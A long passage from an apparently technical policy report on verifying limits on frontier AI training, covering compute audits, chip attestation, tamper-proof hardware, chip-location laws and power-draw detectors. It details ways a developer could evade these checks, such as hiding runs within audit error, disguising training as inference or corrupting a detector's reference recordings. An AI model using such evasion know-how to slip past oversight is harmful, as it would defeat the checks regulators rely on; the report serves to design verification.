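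In the running case, the published shares would not show whether the developer had exceeded the limit for a single run. If the developer used 64% of its cluster for capability research, that would be about 8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, eight times the limit. A forbidden run could be part of that total without making any published figure false. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar objection to relying on totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, and proposes a system that would capture evidence of each workload. The regulator would therefore need the database itself, or an auditor who could search it for groups of jobs that contributed to the same weights.

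### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this figure doesn't come from a working audit.

The cluster in the running case can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the 6% margin is a share of all computing, the account could be wrong by 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP over two years. A developer that used the whole margin could finish the forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in about 16 months.

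To rule out a hidden run of size L, the error must be smaller than L ÷ (C × T), where C is the cluster's computing per year and T is the number of years, so the tolerable error depends heavily on what the regulator wants to rule out.

| What the regulator wants to rule out | Error must be below |
|---|---|
| A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within one year | 7.9% |
| The same run spread over two years | 4.0% |
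| A hidden 10^25 FLOP added to a declared run of 9 × 10^25, within one year | 0.8% |
| A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within one year, on a cluster ten times as large | 0.8% |

An account with a 6% error would be good enough only for the first of these. A little hidden training added to a declared run is especially hard to rule out by accounting for computing. The regulator would do better to look for it in the training transcript, where it would leave a false segment or a final model that doesn't match the transcript.

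A fixed limit becomes harder to check each year as developers' computing capacity grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A developer whose cluster grew at that rate would have more than ten times as much computing after two years. The auditor would then have to be ten times as accurate to rule out an undeclared run of the same size.

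Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and inspectors can measure that flow to within 1%, the measurement could be off by as much as 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements the yearly balance with cameras, seals and frequent interim checks.

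A cap on the share of computing used for research can tolerate much more error than a limit on one run. Suppose a company with a 15% cap secretly uses another 6% of its computing for research, for a true total of 21%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in AI software as proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. With labour unchanged, cutting research from 66% of computing to 15% would slow progress to about 51% of its former rate, and the hidden 6% would raise that to about 60%. The company would progress 16% faster than an honest rival with the same resources, but most of the slowdown would remain. The real slowdown might be greater, since a cap would also leave less computing for the AI agents that now do some of the labour.

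An agreement could also treat some gaps in a developer's records more strictly than others. An auditor would expect broken machines and careless logging to cause thousands of short, unrelated gaps. The auditor should be much more worried if the use of the same 4,000 chips in one building goes unexplained for three months, even if the total unexplained time is smaller. A sensible rule would limit both the total unexplained time and the largest unexplained block. Developers can split training across sites, so the second limit wouldn't stop every hidden run, but it would force a cheat to train less efficiently.

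### Ways to falsify the account

Mislabelled research is probably the hardest kind of cheating to prove, because everything in the database can be accurate except the label. Dean and Larsen warn that it can happen without deliberate deception. Researchers who want more computing than a cap allows have a reason to persuade themselves that their project is about safety.

The random sample of projects is one way to catch mislabelling. If mislabelled projects use 10% of the exempt research computing, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 96% of the time. If they use only 1%, the chance falls to 26% for one report but is above 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports. Someone still has to recognize the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

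Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest avoiding much of this judgement by requiring a company to spend a minimum share of its computing on safety and publish all the code and outputs from that work, with limited exceptions. The company would have little reason to use that share for valuable capability research, because competitors could copy it. The exceptions would need to be drawn carefully, since a company could also use them to hide embarrassing work. In the running case, how a company labels its work matters less, because the promise covers any training run over the limit, whatever its purpose.

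A developer could keep some of its computing out of the inventory by renting it elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so there are plenty of other chips to rent. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report explicitly deny any such use. A company that secretly rented chips would then have to make a false statement instead of just leaving them out of the report.

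An auditor could test the denial by checking the developer's bank records, where a payment of $139 million, roughly the price of a run at the limit, should be visible. Those records might not show chips that a partner provided for free or in exchange for something else, so the auditor should also ask the large cloud companies to confirm what the developer used. A developer can also buy answers from another company's model to help with its research, and those purchases would appear in the accounts as software, not as chips.

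A developer could hide work by declaring it as idle time, because every cluster has some. In the running example, an idle share of 7% would come to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year, more than the 6% error. The developer should therefore have to explain idle time chip by chip, with repair tickets for broken machines and delivery dates for new ones. Physical measurements can test the explanation. Kimpson (2026) found in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that the electric current a chip draws can reveal training that its operator has declared as idle time or inference.

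A developer could also understate how fast its chips worked. Suppose it declares 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, but better software has raised the true speed to 5 × 10^14. Its declared runs then contain 25% more training than it admits, yet an account in chip-hours would still balance. The regulator can catch this by repeating a sample of the work and timing it, or by counting the tokens in the training transcript.

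Running models for customers can feed training when a developer uses the customers' conversations, or rewritten versions of them, as training data. The database entry for each customer job has a field to mark this, and Dean and Larsen count the marked jobs towards capability research. Lifland says an auditor also has to check whether publicly available models are doing AI research that gets back to the company. In the running case, the regulator should count conversations used this way as training data towards the model's total, as it does the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning.

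Some customers' contracts forbid the developer from keeping their transcripts, so an auditor could see how many tokens such a customer used but not what they were for. Checking payments would help here too. If an account used a large amount of computing and the auditor can't find an independent customer who paid roughly the normal price for it, the developer should have to explain why.

### Financial audit as a precedent

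Financial auditors also have to check both that the recorded transactions took place and that none are missing. To check that they took place, auditors pick entries from the company's books and trace them back to invoices and receipts. To find missing transactions, they start from outside documents, such as suppliers' statements, and check that each item appears in the books.

A compute auditor could copy both procedures. It could pick a job from the database and ask for the code and the output. It could also pick a chip from a seller's invoice or a rack in the data centre, choose an hour at random, and ask what the chip was doing then. 300 such questions would very probably expose a database that left out 1% of chip-hours, by the same arithmetic as for sampled training segments. This works only for chips that the auditor knows exist, so the auditor should start from other companies' records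 as well as the developer's own.

Auditors learned to check more than a client's paperwork after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of its assets were fictitious, including inventory in warehouses that didn't exist. Its auditors had examined the documents but hadn't inspected the inventory. The profession then made it standard practice to attend inventory counts and to ask a client's customers directly what they owed. The equivalent checks on an AI developer are counting the chips in its buildings and asking its cloud providers how much computing it rents.

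Auditors also tolerate some error. They often start with a threshold of 5% of a company's pre-tax profit, on the theory that a smaller error is unlikely to change an investor's decision. By the same reasoning, the error allowed in the running case should be based on the 10^26 FLOP limit, not on a percentage of the computing the developer owns.

The comparison with financial auditing has limits. A sale leaves a record with the buyer, but an hour of computing on a developer's own chip may leave no outside trace except electricity use. There is also no agreed definition of capability research yet, whereas accountants have had generations to agree on what counts as revenue. Finally, companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may hesitate to lose a client. An AI agreement could avoid this conflict of interest by having the regulator appoint the auditor.

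The engineering should cost little compared with the chips. One 100-byte record per chip per minute would add up to about 5 terabytes a year for the whole cluster. If the work needed 20 engineers and auditors at $500,000 each (assumed figures), it would cost $10 million a year, or 0.6% of the $1.75 billion that a year of the cluster's time is worth at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the effort would go into making sure all computing is recorded. Scheduling software already records most large jobs, but engineers sometimes log in to machines directly, and rented chips may report their use in a different format. People who understand the research would also have to spend time sorting it by purpose.

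Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little setup time, but that preparing first would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Developers may worry more about secrecy than about the engineering, because competitors could infer from a sudden change in the fortnightly shares of computing that a new model was coming. Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audit, so a developer could begin with a confidential account and send outsiders only a hash of it.

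### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 contains a real promise to test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Amodei said the main purpose was to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

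Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether anyone could tell if the delay was genuine, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models and planned all along to spend these weeks on the later stages of their training.

A compute account could show that no pretraining of the next model took place in those weeks. To check this, an outsider would need a list of all the chips that Anthropic owned or rented, and the database entry for every large job, with its code, data and starting weights. Anthropic could also publish a hash of the starting weights when pretraining began in January and later reveal the seed that produced them, so that the outsider could confirm that the model had no earlier training. A 6% error in the account would matter little, because if pretraining would have occupied the whole cluster, Anthropic could hide at most two and a half days'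 worth of it in six weeks.

Archimedes' question is harder to answer because a delay has to be judged against what would otherwise have happened. An outsider would need older records, such as the training schedule from September, the reservation of chips for November, and the memo in which managers decided to wait. The delay was real if the schedule set aside half the cluster from mid-November and engineers then released those chips to other teams, but not if nobody had planned to start before January. These records would be much more persuasive if outsiders had received their hashes before the announcement.

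Even a genuine delay of this kind may change little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project used its model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their algorithms while they wait, and the run that starts in January will benefit from those improvements. Lifland calls this accumulated progress a "software overhang" and adds that other companies or China could steal it in the meantime.

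Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because a company can fall behind its competitors without much change in when somebody builds a dangerous system. The two-to-three-day figure also depends on a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions.

The same model gives a larger effect for another step Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a new AI model in capability research. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. To check the wait, the auditor would need a different part of the account, the entries for internal inference. Pretraining uses a large block of chips for weeks, but a researcher can consult a new AI model in seconds, so the auditor would have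 to search those entries for any use of it during the 14 days.

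## Attestation by the chips themselves

The entries in a compute account come from the developer's own scheduling software, which the developer can change. Attestation moves part of this record-keeping into the chips. An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, of what it is and what software it runs. In the running case, the developer could store these statements for every chip throughout 2027 and 2028, and the regulator could then check the signatures in 2029 without relying on the developer's database.

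Several other features use the same hardware as attestation but do different jobs. Encryption hides data from anyone without the key but doesn't show which program produced it. Location tracking estimates where a chip is, which attestation doesn't establish, since a smuggled chip can still give a valid report about its software. Remote shut-off lets somebody stop a chip from working, whereas attestation only produces evidence. In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told Reuters that a planned bill would have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up. Neither measure would reveal what a licensed chip was computing.

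### From a factory key to a signed report

Attestation starts at the factory, where the maker gives each chip a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. Nvidia's engineers describe this for the H100 chip in *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* (Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues, 2023). The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

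When the machine starts up, it measures its software, which means hashing it. A small program fixed in the hardware hashes the next program before handing over control, that program hashes the one after it, and so on. Each hash goes into a running value:

m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(program))

This applies the hash chain of a tamper-evident log to programs, with H as the hash function. If the developer alters the third of five programs, the final value changes, and the fourth and fifth programs can't restore the original value.

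The Verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip puts this number and its measurements into a report, which it signs with the private key. The random number stops the developer from presenting last month's report as today's. The Verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, confirms that the maker has not revoked the key, and looks up the measurements on a list of approved software. A measurement that is not on the list shows only that something has changed. A harmless security update and a hidden training program would both produce an unlisted measurement, so someone has to keep the list current.

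An AI job normally needs two such reports. The Nvidia chip measures its own firmware and settings. The AI code starts on an ordinary processor from a company such as Intel or AMD, so that processor has to measure the code. The Verifier also needs evidence that the two chips were working together. If either report is unreliable, the Verifier can't be sure which AI code was running.

Because no regulator will be sending the developer random numbers in January 2027, the developer could use public ones, as it could for choosing which training segments to keep. It could then send a hash of each batch of reports to outside witnesses within the hour. Together, the public number and the witnesses' receipt prove that the chip signed the report after the number was published and before the witnesses received the hash. One report per chip per hour would come to 1.75 billion reports over two years, or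 about nine terabytes at an assumed five kilobytes each. That is less than a single full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

### Enclaves and their cost

Attestation is most useful together with an enclave, a protected area in which a program can run without the machine's owner reading or altering it. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, decrypts it only inside the chip, and blocks access by the operating system and its administrators. Running programs this way is called confidential computing, and it was designed for customers who rent machines from a cloud company and don't want the company to see their data. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation report and uses it to check that the right program is loaded in the enclave.

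Developers can already switch this on. Nvidia has offered it since the H100, and cloud companies including Microsoft rent out machines that support it. The feature was at first poorly suited to large training runs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that it did not yet support work spread over several AI chips, and that Nvidia had suggested the next generation would. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would protect all 72 AI chips in a rack. The cluster in the running case would fill about 1,400 such racks, so traffic between racks would need protection too. Petrie and colleagues reported that Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between its servers.

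The slowdown depends mostly on how much data has to leave the chip. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 7% for most typical queries to a language model, and almost none for the largest model they tested. Some of them work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, but the result is plausible because the arithmetic runs at full speed. Training slows down much more because the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues at the University of Southern California found that with four chips, each training step took on average eight times as long, and in the worst case almost 42 times.

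In the running case, a 7% slowdown would lengthen a 29-day run to 31 days, while an eightfold slowdown would lengthen it to nearly eight months, which no developer would accept. Nvidia's newer chips encrypt the links between them in hardware, and the company says this causes almost no slowdown. A developer should test that on its own training code before promising a regulator anything. It could start with the chips that serve customers, where the measured slowdown is already small.

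Some large services already publish the software that their enclaves run. Signal, the messaging app, has used an Intel enclave since 2017 to find which of a user's contacts have accounts, and it publishes the code so that outsiders can compute the expected measurement. Apple's and WhatsApp's AI servers work similarly, using the public ledgers described earlier. These services show that attestation can work for very many users. But they attest to how a company handles its users' data, and nobody relies on them to check how the company trained a model.

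### What a valid report leaves open

A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. Suppose the approved list includes a program called "customer inference server". The report can prove that this exact file was running, but the file might also contain code that trains a model. To rule that out, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it, and confirm that the result has the same hash. Even then, the program may have a bug that lets the developer change its behaviour after start-up.

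Programs that load other programs cause a similar problem. Most AI research runs on Python, which reads its instructions from ordinary text files. If the chip measures only Python, the report will be the same whether Python then runs a small safety test or forbidden training. The approved software therefore has to hash every file it loads and add the hashes to the report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists this among the open research problems. Even with trustworthy system software, a Verifier would still need a way to confirm which AI code is running and where the model and data are, even if the Prover has tried to disguise them.

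Attestation also can't show that a developer has declared all its chips, because the signatures on the reports it submits will all pass even if it withholds reports from other chips. The regulator still has to check the inventory against outside records, as in any other compute account. If a chip appears on a seller's invoices but sent no reports for three months, the developer would need to explain why.

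### When the suspect owns the machine

Researchers with physical access to servers have broken enclaves that were in commercial use. In *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security firm Synkhronix used inexpensive equipment to obtain secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. With those keys, the team could make unprotected AI work on Nvidia chips look protected. Other academic groups, including one at KU Leuven in Belgium, had broken older generations of enclaves shortly before. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind.

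That reply is reasonable for the cloud. A cloud company controls its buildings, has little reason to attack its own customers, and would lose a lot of business if caught doing so. A customer who trusts the company's guards mainly needs protection against hackers and dishonest administrators. In a safety agreement, however, the party with physical access is the one under suspicion. The developer in the running case owns the machines, employs the guards, and would have two years to work on the machines in private.

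The regulator can limit the damage in two ways. It can match each report to a particular machine on the invoices, so that a stolen key works for only one machine and the developer would have to attack thousands. It can also require the outside receipts. The developer then can't use an attack published in 2028 to forge reports from 2027, because the witnesses already hold the hashes of the originals. Neither measure helps against a developer that discovered the attack first and kept it secret.

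### A guarantee processor in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to build AI chips that could resist tampering, even by their owners. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the idea, and Petrie, Dalrymple and colleagues developed it in a report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

Each AI chip, with all of its memory, would sit in a tamper-proof case alongside a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could also observe part of the AI chip's internal state. The guarantee processor would encrypt and sign what it sent, and the processors in a cluster could combine their records. A Verifier could then receive a single signed claim, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without learning the exact number or how the developer trained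 it. According to Petrie and colleagues, the devices could also support the claim that a given set of them had never been used to train a model above a threshold. This is almost exactly what the regulator wants to know in 2029, but the claim would cover only those devices.

If anyone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would wipe the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

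The guarantee processor could only report, or it could also enforce rules. For example, it could refuse to continue a training run above a certain size without a safety evaluation, or require an unexpired licence. The chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between could set those rules. To keep the rules and security fixes current, the processor might have to install a firmware update every three months or block the AI chip from operating. In the running case, chip time is worth $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so a botched update would be expensive.

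Banks already keep cryptographic keys in devices that erase their contents when opened, but those devices are small and run cool. A modern AI chip can use more than a kilowatt, and its case would have to let power, data and cooling through while keeping probes out. Repairs would also be difficult, because a technician who had to open a case would destroy the keys inside. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and traced more than half of them to the AI chips. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly 30 chip faults a day, though restarting the machine fixes many of them.

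The added cost per chip may be tolerable. If the case and the extra processor added $1,000 to a $30,000 chip (both assumed figures), equipping the whole cluster would cost $100 million, less than one run at the limit. Development time is a bigger obstacle. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues thought the key components could be ready "in the coming years", and they expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. New chips generally take several years to go from design to mass production. A developer that wants evidence from January 2027 therefore can't wait for flexHEGs.

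Baker and colleagues also think the strongest versions are hard to build, because they need redesigned hardware around the chip. They suggest that simpler devices that intercept traffic between chips could be fitted to existing machines. They are wary of any verification tool that can also enforce rules, and would require several parties to approve an enforcement action.

Nvidia opposes built-in control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in shut-off would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, which the government abandoned after researchers found weaknesses. The objection is strong against flexHEGs that enforce rules from outside, but weaker against those that only sign reports,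 because someone who stole a key from one of these could at worst produce false evidence.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American legislators have focused on the location of chips, because smugglers take them to China despite export controls. A bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require exporters of advanced AI chips to include a way to verify where the chips are.

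One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't make it look closer. The check can therefore show that a chip is near an approved data centre, unless somebody has copied its key and is answering from there. Real networks also add delays, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

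The bill allows facility inspections and "company attestations" as alternatives to this method, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). These attestations are assurances from companies, not reports signed by chips. An early draft also didn't require kill switches, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

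The industry disagrees with the bill's supporters about whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The fund also complains that trade groups oppose deploying the technology until someone has validated it worldwide, when that validation would itself require deployment.

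Congress now seems likely to pass some version of the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this one was not yet law on 4 December. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to add the three measures, and Beijing has been objecting since then.

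The Chip Security Act's deadlines are late for anyone who wants evidence from 2027. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department a year to require basic location checks, two years to assess stronger ones, and up to two more to require those. If the President signed that version this month, the basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and the stronger ones until December 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text mentions only "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move the chips back before the next one.

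Nvidia is moving sooner. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). A new compliance chief will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

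The regulator could not learn from any of this how large a training run was, and the committee's text covers only chips that leave the United States. Rehman points to a clause that would let the Commerce Department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. These records could still help with the inventory, because they would show whether a developer was using chips abroad that it had left out of its account. Rehman argues that the record-keeping should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty.

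### Attested chips from a distrusted maker

In the earlier example, a run used 50,000 chips from 1 March to 9 May 2027, but the manager logged it as ending on 22 April. If the developer had kept hourly attestation reports and sent their hashes to witnesses, the regulator could check that date. Reports identifying the training program on those chips until 9 May would show that the logged date is false. The reports don't include a count of operations, but the regulator can work out the run's true size from the number of chips and the running time.

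Now suppose the reports agree with the manager, but the regulator distrusts the chipmaker. A valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed the report. The chipmaker could have kept copies of the keys and given them to the developer, certified keys that aren't in any chip, or built in a hidden way to falsify the measurements. The regulator would have ordinary commercial grounds for suspicion, since chipmakers invest in their customers. Nvidia, for example, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, so a regulator using those chips to check Google's training would have to trust Google.

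The regulator could compare the circuits of randomly chosen chips with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably as another unsolved problem. Even a perfect scan could not reveal whether the factory had kept a copy of a key. Baker and colleagues warn that a Verifier may have to insist on replacing insecure chips. At $30,000 each, replacing the cluster's chips would cost $3 billion, and new chips in 2029 would not make the reports from 2027 more trustworthy.

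The regulator should therefore ask who would have had to cooperate in a forgery. If it suspects the developer but not the chipmaker, the reports are good evidence, provided nobody has broken the enclaves. If it thinks the two might have worked together, it should give the reports little weight until it has checked them against something neither company controls, such as power measurements from outside the chip. A rival state would probably begin with that suspicion about any American chip, and might accept only hardware it had helped to build.

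## Sensors and network taps outside the chip

Outside measurement means collecting evidence from a data centre's power supply and network cables with instruments that the Verifier controls. It suits a regulator who distrusts both the developer and the chipmaker, because the readings never pass through the chips or the developer's software. The regulator has to trust the instruments instead, so someone other than the developer should own and seal them.

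Chips also report their own power draw, temperature and clock speed, but software under the operator's control collects these readings, so they are not outside measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while a hidden job runs.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

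Each training step runs a batch of data through the model, calculates how each weight contributed to the model's errors, and then updates the weights. Inference only runs data through the model. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update distinguishes training most clearly. The chip's power briefly dips during the update, probably because memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limits it.

A training run on many chips also draws power in a regular cycle. The chips compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, with power draw falling by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests arrive at random and the software keeps adding them to the work in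 progress.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases, but only 48% to 88% in the fourth, which mixed small updates to a few weights with a lot of inference. Adding a rule to detect a dip in power raised the fourth result to at least 98%.

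### Metering a whole building

A regulator is more likely to get a meter on a building or a rack than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore simulated the power draw of a data centre whose operator had declared inference but was running one large training job instead. Their software tracked the rhythm of the training run in the power draw, even as that rhythm sped up and slowed down. It detected the run in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no such run.

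The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers about a whole cycle, so the highs and lows cancel out. In the simulation, detection then fell to 32%. An ordinary electricity bill would show the building's total energy use but not how its power draw rose and fell during each cycle.

Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only varying the work per step by large amounts often succeeded. The best version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a test on a model with 30 million weights, training disguised this way needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

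Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the method on a real data centre, and they point out that some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm. A battery that charges and discharges with each cycle can also flatten the load that the meter measures, and a developer might install one innocently, to protect the electricity grid from the swings. The regulator would then need a meter between the battery and the chips, or on the battery itself.

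### Why power can't measure the size of a run

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that measuring electricity use gives a regulator only a weak limit on how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the numbers being multiplied, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. A developer can run its declared work with little energy, claim that the work needed more, and use the difference for hidden work.

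Leaving out a smaller term for overheads such as fans, the most hidden work that the energy total allows, as a share of the chip's capacity, is

β = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden

In this formula, h is the share of capacity the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden one might take. As an invented example, suppose the declared work uses half the capacity, each declared operation takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one takes 0.8. Then β = 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the regulator could not rule out hidden work equal to a quarter of the chip's capacity. Hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

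On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues put β at 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster, less precise number format than the declared work. With a schedule designed to defeat the meter, β was at least 0.41. If the verifier could repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and had every other advantage they considered, β fell to 0.059. The cluster in the running case could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, so a β of 0.41 would allow enough hidden computation for ten forbidden runs, and a β of 0.059 would allow enough for one. Power readings are therefore much more useful for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount.

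### A detector that knows only permitted work

A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss a disguise that nobody thought of. In November 2026 Kimpson tested an alternative on one H200 chip, recording 23.4 hours of its supply current. The detector was trained only on permitted work, which in this case was idling, reading prompts and generating answers. It scored each five-second window of current by how much it differed from that work. The alarm threshold was the score that 95% of windows in separate recordings of permitted work fell below.

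The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor on a separate day, with training episodes of five seconds to four minutes hidden in declared inference. To limit false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five windows were flagged. It caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, but in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began, probably left over from the previous episode.

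The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes. It raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, which is too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. A regulator could not investigate them all, so it would have to look for groups of chips that raised alarms together.

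An alarm means only that the work differed from what the developer declared. Non-AI computing kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. This would suit an agreement that requires the developer to declare everything it runs. However, the detector needs recordings of each kind of work, and a real data centre serves many models under varying loads. Kimpson used one model with 168 million weights and did not adapt the disguises to the detector. The result is good evidence that the method can work on one chip, but it only weakly supports using the method on a cluster whose owner has two years to study the monitor.

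Detectors trained on examples of cheating also have trouble with unfamiliar work. When Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, one labelled all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other completely missed one of the disguised runs.

### How a bad reference recording fails silently

The regulator records the chip doing permitted work, and these recordings are called the reference. The developer controls the chip during the recording. If the developer secretly trains a model during that time, the detector can learn to accept training.

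Kimpson's threshold came from 340 windows, about 28 minutes of electrical current readings. Adding only 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, put training in the top 5% of scores and raised the threshold to that level. The detector then missed every window of the best-disguised run. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work than before, so it would have appeared to a regulator to be working well.

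An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the detector but kept it in those used to set its threshold, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of both, the failure was obvious, because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time.

The regulator can look for silent failures by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The test has to resemble disguised training, because the detector with 18 corrupted windows still flagged over 99% of ordinary training and so could pass an easier test. Inspectors should also watch the chip while the reference is recorded, and repeat the recording on several days. In one check, a monitor using a reference made from a few minutes of inference wrongly flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days.

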